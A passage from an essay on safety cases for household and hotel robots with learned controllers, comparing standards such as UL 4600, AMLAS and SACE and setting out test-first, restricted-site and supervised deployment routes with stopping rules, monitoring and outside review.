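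| ISO 13482 (2014) | Mechanical and other hazards of personal-care robots | Industrial workplaces, and detailed tests of a learned controller's judgement |

BSI, the British standards body, identified the gaps in the three ISO standards when it made the case for ISO 25785-1. *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (Automation World, 2026) reports that the third part of the more recent American series was published in September and covers what companies using the robots must do day to day.

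These standards give wheeled workplace robots a commercial advantage. Their makers can use an arm standard and a vehicle standard, and need to make their own argument only about how the two parts interact. Makers of walking robots, and of home robots with learned controllers, have to build much of the safety argument themselves. Certificates for the battery, the emergency stop and the arm's force are still worth having, because they support claims that the firm would otherwise have to prove from scratch.

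### Whether to make testing mandatory now

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require that robots pass safety evaluations and be certified before public use. Each robot would come with a document describing its training data, safety benchmark results, safeguards and the settings it was designed for. Governments could then make it illegal to operate the robot outside those settings, and could audit the maker. The requirements would vary with the risk, so a robotic toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine.

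They consider whether the market might do this by itself, since a company could use safety as a selling point, as Apple does with privacy. But they expect the rewards for shipping quickly to encourage a race, and the rough liability figures above support that expectation. As a precedent, they cite the EU's drone rules, which require every drone to have a remote pilot who takes responsibility for the flight, and require pilots of high-risk drones to pass theoretical and practical courses. People who remotely operate humanoids in strangers' homes don't have to pass any course.

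It is hard to decide what tests the robots should have to pass. Perlo and colleagues concede that few suitable benchmarks exist and that ordinary consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, aren't equipped to evaluate these machines. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and social effects.

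A bad test could do lasting damage because firms would train their controllers to pass it, regulators would treat a pass as proof of safety, and companies that had built products around it would resist changes. A law based on scores from the *ManiGuard* simulator, which predicted task success far better than safety violations, could have certified unsafe robots. Lee also questions whose behaviour a test treats as normal. If engineers calibrate a robot to a healthy adult's gait, it may react badly to an 85-year-old with a walking frame, and he notes that the committees writing the standard don't systematically represent older people. He still wants enforceable rules, but he worries that poor assumptions will become fixed in products and standards before anyone questions them.

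Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility, prefers voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Voluntary standards are easier to revise, but Agility has a stake in this choice because it helps to shape them and would have to pay for compulsory tests. They also do little to stop a firm from ignoring them to launch first.

The argument against early rules is strong for tests of a robot's judgement but weak for much of its hardware. Regulators already know how to measure how hard an arm pushes, how far it travels after a stop command, what the robot does when it loses its connection and, using a toddler-sized dummy, how badly a falling robot would hurt a child. A law could require those measurements now and leave out tests of judgement until researchers can show that the scores predict what a robot does.

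Compulsory reporting is even less likely to commit regulators to the wrong test. Regulators could require firms to report injuries, falls, emergency stops and hours of operation, including how many of those hours were under teleoperation. Reporting would give regulators the data they need to write better tests and make it harder for a firm with a poor safety record to keep expanding, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous robot out of the first homes.

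## What a safety case must contain under each route

In the United States, nobody outside the kitchen firm has to approve its robot before it enters the first home, so the firm's own safety case may be the only check. To write it, the firm can draw on UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE, three published guides that are easier to apply to a machine with one job than to a robot that takes any instruction.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

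UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600, an American standard for judging the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. It lists topics that a safety case must address, such as risk analysis, testing and data integrity. It also requires certain documents, including a hazard log, but leaves the design process to the developer. Because the standard sets no pass mark for safety, two firms could both conform while accepting very different injury rates.

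A robot firm could use most of that list today, but the list has a large gap on supervision. UL 4600 is written for vehicles that operate without a human supervisor, and it doesn't cover whether an operator stays alert or takes over properly. It therefore gives no guidance on the safeguard that a firm on the supervised route depends on most. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

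*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) deals with a single learned component, such as a detector. It divides the work into six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it in the machine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

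The hardest stage for a robot firm is setting the requirements, because engineers have to turn a safety need into something they can measure. In the AMLAS example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the detector, this becomes a rule that each box it draws round a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A kitchen robot's detector could have a similar rule, but there is no equivalent for the movements the robot's learned controller produces, because whether a movement is safe depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

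SACE covers the whole machine. Hawkins and colleagues split its top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it stays safe if it leaves. Developers list the situations the machine will meet, identify the hazardous ones, write rules for safe behaviour, and pass requirements down to each part. They must also supply their own definition of "sufficiently safe", which is difficult even for cars. When the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three comparisons with human drivers, no option won a majority.

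Open-ended tasks make SACE harder to apply for two reasons. First, the list of situations can't be complete, which Hawkins and colleagues accept even for an ordinary street. Hodge and colleagues add that developers may not fully know the operating environment at design time, and that SACE encourages simulation without much guidance on how to cover the domain. Second, requirements are hard to pass down to parts when a single network turns camera images into movements, because it has no separate planning part to test.

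Most of the testable requirements therefore apply to the equipment around the controller. AMLAS allows a firm to prove less about a learned component if a component without machine learning provides a backup. A firm that wants to deploy early can rely heavily on this allowance.

### One robot, tested first

Suppose the kitchen firm's robot has wheels and two arms, clears tables and loads dishwashers. It could hit someone, drop a glass or trap a finger in the dishwasher. It could also leave a hazard behind, such as an open dishwasher door at shin height or a detergent tablet within a toddler's reach. The firm's limit is still one serious injury per million hours. The three outlines that follow are invented, and each includes a stopping rule, set in advance, for taking robots out of service.

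On the test-first route, the top claim is that the robot stays within that limit in ordinary homes with nobody supervising it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The firm has found the important hazards | A hazard log, hospital injury records, automated searches for failures, and few new kinds of hazard in the latest test homes |
| The tests cover the operating domain | Trials in homes chosen at random from those of likely customers |
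| Test results predict harm in the field | Matched simulated and real trials that count harm as well as task success |
| The predicted injury rate is within the limit | How often each hazard arises, how often the robot fails, and how often a failure injures someone |
| The robot detects when it has left its domain and becomes safe | Tests on both sides of the boundary, with and without a load |

The fourth claim needs a lot of testing. Suppose that once every 100 hours a child comes within reach while the robot is carrying something hot, and that one failure in ten would cause a serious injury. If the robot passes 3,000 independent trials of this situation without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in 1,000. The injury rate is then below 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one per million hours, which uses the whole limit on a single hazard. If ten such hazards share the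 limit equally, each needs 30,000 trials.

No firm will stage 300,000 real encounters with dummies. Most of them have to be simulated, so the third claim has to hold. Simulation can miss limits in the hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris whose software appeared in simulation to meet requirements that the physical hardware could not fully meet. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example: developers train a model on sharp simulated images, then fit the robot with a lower-resolution camera.

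The fifth claim is difficult because robots often can't measure the boundary of their domain directly. SACE (Hawkins et al.) describes a car that uses its fastest automatic wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. If the kitchen robot's domain excludes children, it might stop for anyone under 1.3 metres tall, but then it would also stop for some wheelchair users and keep working near a tall ten-year-old. The robot should also stay stopped for a minimum time, so that a child running in and out of the room doesn't keep restarting it.

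The strongest defeater, or reason to doubt the safety case, is that families do things nobody thought to test. More trials in empty rented homes can't refute it, and trials with families present are already deployment. The firm can reduce the doubt with physical limits on the robot, or openly accept it as residual risk.

The stopping rule could require withdrawing every robot that runs the same controller if there is a serious injury or a dangerous event of a kind missing from the hazard log. The safety case also needs a rule for signs of trouble that emerge more slowly. If the tests predicted 10 close approaches a month and the fleet records 20, the prediction is probably wrong, because if it were right, 20 or more would occur in only about one month in 290.

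The firm can widen the domain once its predictions have held up in the homes it already serves and it has repeated the tests for the new kinds of homes. Accurate predictions for childless homes are a reason to trust the method, but the firm still has to apply it to homes with children.

### The same robot behind a locked door

On the restricted-site route, the robot clears a hotel's banquet room after the guests have left and loads the dishwashers next door. The safety case's top claim is that, whatever the controller does, no one is within reach of the robot, or of anything it drops or throws, while it can move.

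| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The walls and doors contain the robot and flying objects | Impact tests, and the arm's top speed with the software limits switched off |
| Opening a door stops the robot before anyone can reach it | Tests of the door switches, and stopping distances with a full load |
| Nobody is inside when the robot restarts | A restart button outside the rooms, and a search before anyone presses it |
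| The dishes that leave are safe to use | Staff inspections for chips, dirt and broken glass |

Engineers can establish most of this with a tape measure and a stopwatch. If the arm can't exceed 4 metres per second, a plate it throws from a height of one metre will land at most 2.4 metres away, before any bounce, so an open serving hatch has to be much further away. If the robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop after a door opens, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second will get 1.3 metres into the room. Everything the arm can reach has to be further than that from the door, with an extra margin for people who run.

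The last claim in the table is easy to forget because a barrier keeps guests away from the robot but not from the things it handles. A shard of glass in a clean cup can hurt someone at breakfast the next day.

The strongest defeater is that staff will tape over the door switch to keep the robot from stopping whenever someone fetches a tray. A hatch for trays would remove much of the temptation, and the firm could record switch signals and make unannounced visits. The firm also has to allow for people who aren't staff. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists trespassers among the uncontrolled factors that human-operated systems can often manage better.

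If anyone is inside while the robot can move, that site stops, even if nobody is hurt. The other sites stop too if they could have the same fault.

This case allows an unusually wide range of new tasks. The robot can learn to stack chairs without a new argument about its judgement, as long as the barrier still contains every danger. Using bleach would require a new argument, because fumes can get under a door. Opening the rooms to staff while the robot works would make the top claim false, so the firm would need a different case, based on detecting people. Farrell and colleagues describe a possible starting point for that case, a monitor that checked the distance between a robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse, using limits from standards for robots that work with people.

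### The same robot with an operator watching

On the supervised route, the robot works in homes while one operator watches it through its cameras. The safety case's top claim is that the robot, the operator and the physical limits together keep serious injuries to at most one per million hours, even though the controller can't yet be trusted alone.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot can't hit or press hard enough to cause serious injury in most accidents | Force and pressure measurements, including with cutlery in the hand |
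| The hazardous objects are out of reach before work starts | Recordings showing how often customers leave out knives, hot drinks or detergent |
| Operators catch nearly all hazardous mistakes in time | Unannounced staged mistakes, with normal workloads and at the end of shifts |
| The robot becomes safe if the connection fails | Disconnection tests at every stage of the job, including with a full load |
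| The controller's mistakes are no more frequent or faster than the firm assumed | Laboratory trials, then counts from early visits |

Unlike UL 4600, SACE addresses the operator. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish reacting from being ready to take control, and mention that car drivers took about 35 seconds to steady their steering after a handover. If the kitchen operator needed as long to understand what the robot was holding, the robot would have to hold a stack of plates safely for that time. It is therefore safer to give operators a stop command they can use without knowing what the robot is holding, and to let them steer only afterwards.

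Hawkins and colleagues also warn that operators lose skill when they rarely take over, and that an operator who misunderstands a safe action may override it and make matters worse. For example, an operator might level a tray that the robot had tilted to stop a glass sliding. Staged tests should therefore include correct robot behaviour that looks wrong.

The strongest defeater here is that operators may stop paying attention as the robot improves. The first 300 staged mistakes can't rule this out, so the tests have to continue for as long as the service does. Suppose the firm stages 20 mistakes a week and suspends autonomous movement if operators miss two or more in a week. Operators who catch 99% of mistakes would trigger the rule by chance about once a year. If their catch rate fell to 90%, they would trigger it in about three weeks out of five.

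The firm can add a task or give each operator a second robot only after repeating the staged tests under the new conditions. To remove the operators altogether, it needs the test-first safety case, supported by field data.

| | Test-first | Restricted-site | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Injuries stay within the limit with nobody supervising | Nobody is within reach while the robot can move | Injuries stay within the limit while an operator watches |
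| Main evidence | Trials that predict harm | Tests of barriers, switches and stopping | Staged mistakes and force measurements |
| What the firm must know about the controller | How often it endangers people | Very little | How often it makes hazardous mistakes, and how fast they develop |
| Strongest defeater | Families do something nobody tested | Staff bypass a door switch | Operators stop paying attention |
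| Stopping rule | A serious injury, an unlisted hazard or far more close approaches than predicted | Anyone inside while the robot can move | A serious injury or too many missed mistakes |
| Condition for widening | Accurate predictions so far, and new tests | The barrier still contains every danger | New staged tests; without operators, a new case |

### Why future data can't justify the first deployment

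The argument that robots need data from homes to become reliable is circular in a safety case, because the first family would be living with the robot before the data meant to make it safe existed. Supporters of early deployment, such as Børnich of 1X, make this argument, and it may be right as a commercial one.

A firm that deploys before it has good evidence about its controller must therefore rely on safeguards it can demonstrate at launch. It can keep people away from the robot, have someone watch it, or make it too weak and slow to do much harm. The safety case should still include the firm's plan for collecting data, as a commitment to check the assumptions.

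Waymo made these arguments separately. The safety case that Favarò and colleagues describe covers only the service without a human driver, and they dealt with testing by specialists in another publication. They also say that confidence continues to grow during operation, but only after Waymo has judged the predicted or observed risk acceptable.

At each expansion, the firm can reuse evidence from the stage before. After a year behind locked doors, it can use the hotel robots' record of dropped glasses and motor failures to estimate how many mistakes its operators will have to catch in homes, but not to claim that the robot is safe near children. A year of supervised visits could later provide evidence about safety near children, if the firm works out what would have happened had the operators not intervened.

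The same circularity can recur at any stage. If operators always take over when a child comes near, the firm will have no recordings of the controller in that situation, and someone may suggest removing the operators to collect some. The firm could instead let the controller keep running near a child when the robot is handling soft, light objects, while the operator keeps a hand on the stop control.

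### New tasks, new models and absent operators

A change to the robot doesn't invalidate the whole safety case. The firm has to trace which claims relied on whatever changed.

| Change | Claims that survive | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns to put away knives | The strength of the arm, the distance it takes to stop with the same load, and its response to a lost connection if it holds nothing sharp | Hazard analysis, pressure limits with a blade, trials of the controller, and staged mistakes with knives |
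| Engineers update the model | Weight, motor strength, padding, barriers and any separate stop system | Trials of the controller, past failures, some matched simulated and real trials, and staged mistakes if the new ones look different |
| The operator leaves | Hardware limits, and monitor tests that didn't involve an operator | Every claim that relied on someone watching, including what the robot does when it needs help and none arrives |

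Updating the robot takes much more work on the test-first route, because a new model puts most of the evidence in doubt. If the robot works behind a locked door, the firm could update its controller every day, as long as the update can't change the door switches or the arm's top speed. The firm loses that advantage if the speed limit is a setting in the same software, so it has a good reason to keep the safety equipment separate.

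Software can repeat some of the checks automatically. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that when a system changes, evidence left unchanged in its safety case may no longer match the claims. Their method checks a model of the robot's software against written requirements and inserts the new results into the case. They applied it to machines including an unscrewing robot that adapts to new types of screw. For the kitchen robot, the method could prove that the stop software always responds to a lost connection, as long as the model matches the real software. A learned controller has no comparable set of written states to check, so its judgement must still be tested in trials.

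A safety case can also become outdated even if the robot hasn't changed. For example, a couple may buy a robot whose safety case covers only childless homes, then have a baby. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for such changes with methods that detect inputs unlike the training data. But if the training videos included toddlers, these methods won't flag a toddler in the home, even though the safety case excludes toddlers. The firm needs a separate check that the robot is still being used under the conditions the safety case covers, and should periodically ask customers who lives with them.

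### Permission for one robot, one job and one site

In September 2026, the company Wybe Labs proposed that robots should earn permission site by site. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) call for safety tests of the AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and permission to do a particular kind of task at a particular place. Each permission covers one identified robot. The same robot could work alone in a warehouse but need live supervision in a care home.

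Several of their rules address the problems above. Evidence from factories doesn't count towards permission to operate in care homes, and evidence from care homes doesn't count towards permission to operate in private households. A robot that learns from its whole fleet can work only under supervision, unless someone controls the updates at each site. When something goes wrong, the robot must first secure whatever it is holding, then announce its status, withdraw, notify the person responsible and wait.

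The ban on transferring evidence is right for behaviour around people but too strict if it extends to hardware measurements, such as how hard the arm can press.

For a care-home robot to work with less supervision, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of the fallback steps at least 98% of the time, and no unresolved near miss or injury. They present these figures as proposals to be revised using deployment data. The intervention limit allows one intervention in 400 hours, but a robot that needs interventions at twice the permitted rate would still pass about 41% of the time. By the rule of three, 400 hours without a serious injury supports an upper limit on the injury rate of only one per 133 hours. Meeting the threshold can show that a robot copes with a particular building, but evidence about rare injuries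 has to come from elsewhere.

Applying the same threshold to homes would also be expensive. Supervising each household for four hours a day would take 100 days, and at $40 an hour the operator would cost $16,000, nearly as much as a NEO. A more practical scheme might combine evidence from the whole fleet with a short inspection of each kitchen for stairs, gas stoves, weak connections and children.

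Eide and Holt would suspend a permission automatically after a minor injury or near miss, and revoke it after an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person. A sales department would find it hard to argue with automatic rules. However, a care home that relies on its robot would have a reason not to record near misses. Each permission also covers only one robot, so in a fleet of 1,000, suspending one permission would not stop the other 999 robots with the same controller. The firm would therefore need a fleet-wide stopping rule as well.

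### Monitoring, reporting and outside review

According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, work on a safety case continues throughout the system's life. SACE covers only the work before deployment, so a firm that follows it has to plan later monitoring separately.

UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators, which test whether the claims in the case are still true. The supervised case, for instance, assumes that customers put knives out of reach. If recordings show knives on 3% of tables, the assumption is false, and the firm has to change the case or the service even if nobody has been cut.

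The firm should also track risk separately for different groups of people. Koopman (2024) defines "acceptable" as meeting every safety constraint, which is stricter than keeping the average risk low. A robot could stay within one injury per million hours overall and still be far more dangerous to people who use walking frames. If the case includes a constraint for them, a low overall injury rate isn't enough to satisfy it.

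Incident reports should cover what the robot did after the event as well as what caused it. In March 2023, about half a year before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, UL added requirements on behaviour after an incident. Cruise later admitted giving investigators a report that left out the dragging, so an outside reviewer should get the original sensor records, from before the event until the robot was secure. Reviewers also need the robot's total operating hours, with and without an operator.

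UL 4600 requires both self-assessment and independent assessment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that under the first edition, the independent assessor could be an employee of the company. The second edition gave the assessor a more substantive role. For a robot entering homes, the assessor should be able to choose some of the test homes, stage mistakes without warning the operators and block a release. An assessor who only reads the company's documents will struggle to find a hazard that the company missed.

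### When the decision comes first

Safety cases can become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, citing Leveson (2020) on safety cases' natural tendency towards confirmation bias. A firm that has announced a launch date will look for evidence that the robot is ready, and the people writing the case may leave out whatever doesn't fit. Favarò and colleagues hope that publishing Waymo's methods will counter this suspicion, but a firm can follow a published method and still cherry-pick evidence.

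Adding documents to a safety case won't fix a bad argument. If AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component, a reviewer of a whole robot could spend weeks confirming that every document exists without asking whether the robot might scald someone. UL 4600 has a similar weakness, because its assessments concentrate on whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed, and a complete case can still contain a bad argument.

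Before the results arrive, the firm can write down its injury limit, the length of each test, the stopping rules and the results that would delay the launch. It can give dated copies to the outside reviewer, who will then notice if the limit changes after a failed test. The firm could also pay a separate team to look for defeaters and publish the ones it has accepted as residual risk.

SACE (Hawkins et al.) points out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. For a home robot, those people include children and visitors who will never read the safety case. The reviewer could ask on their behalf when the case last delayed a release or removed a task. If it never has, the firm should have to explain why.
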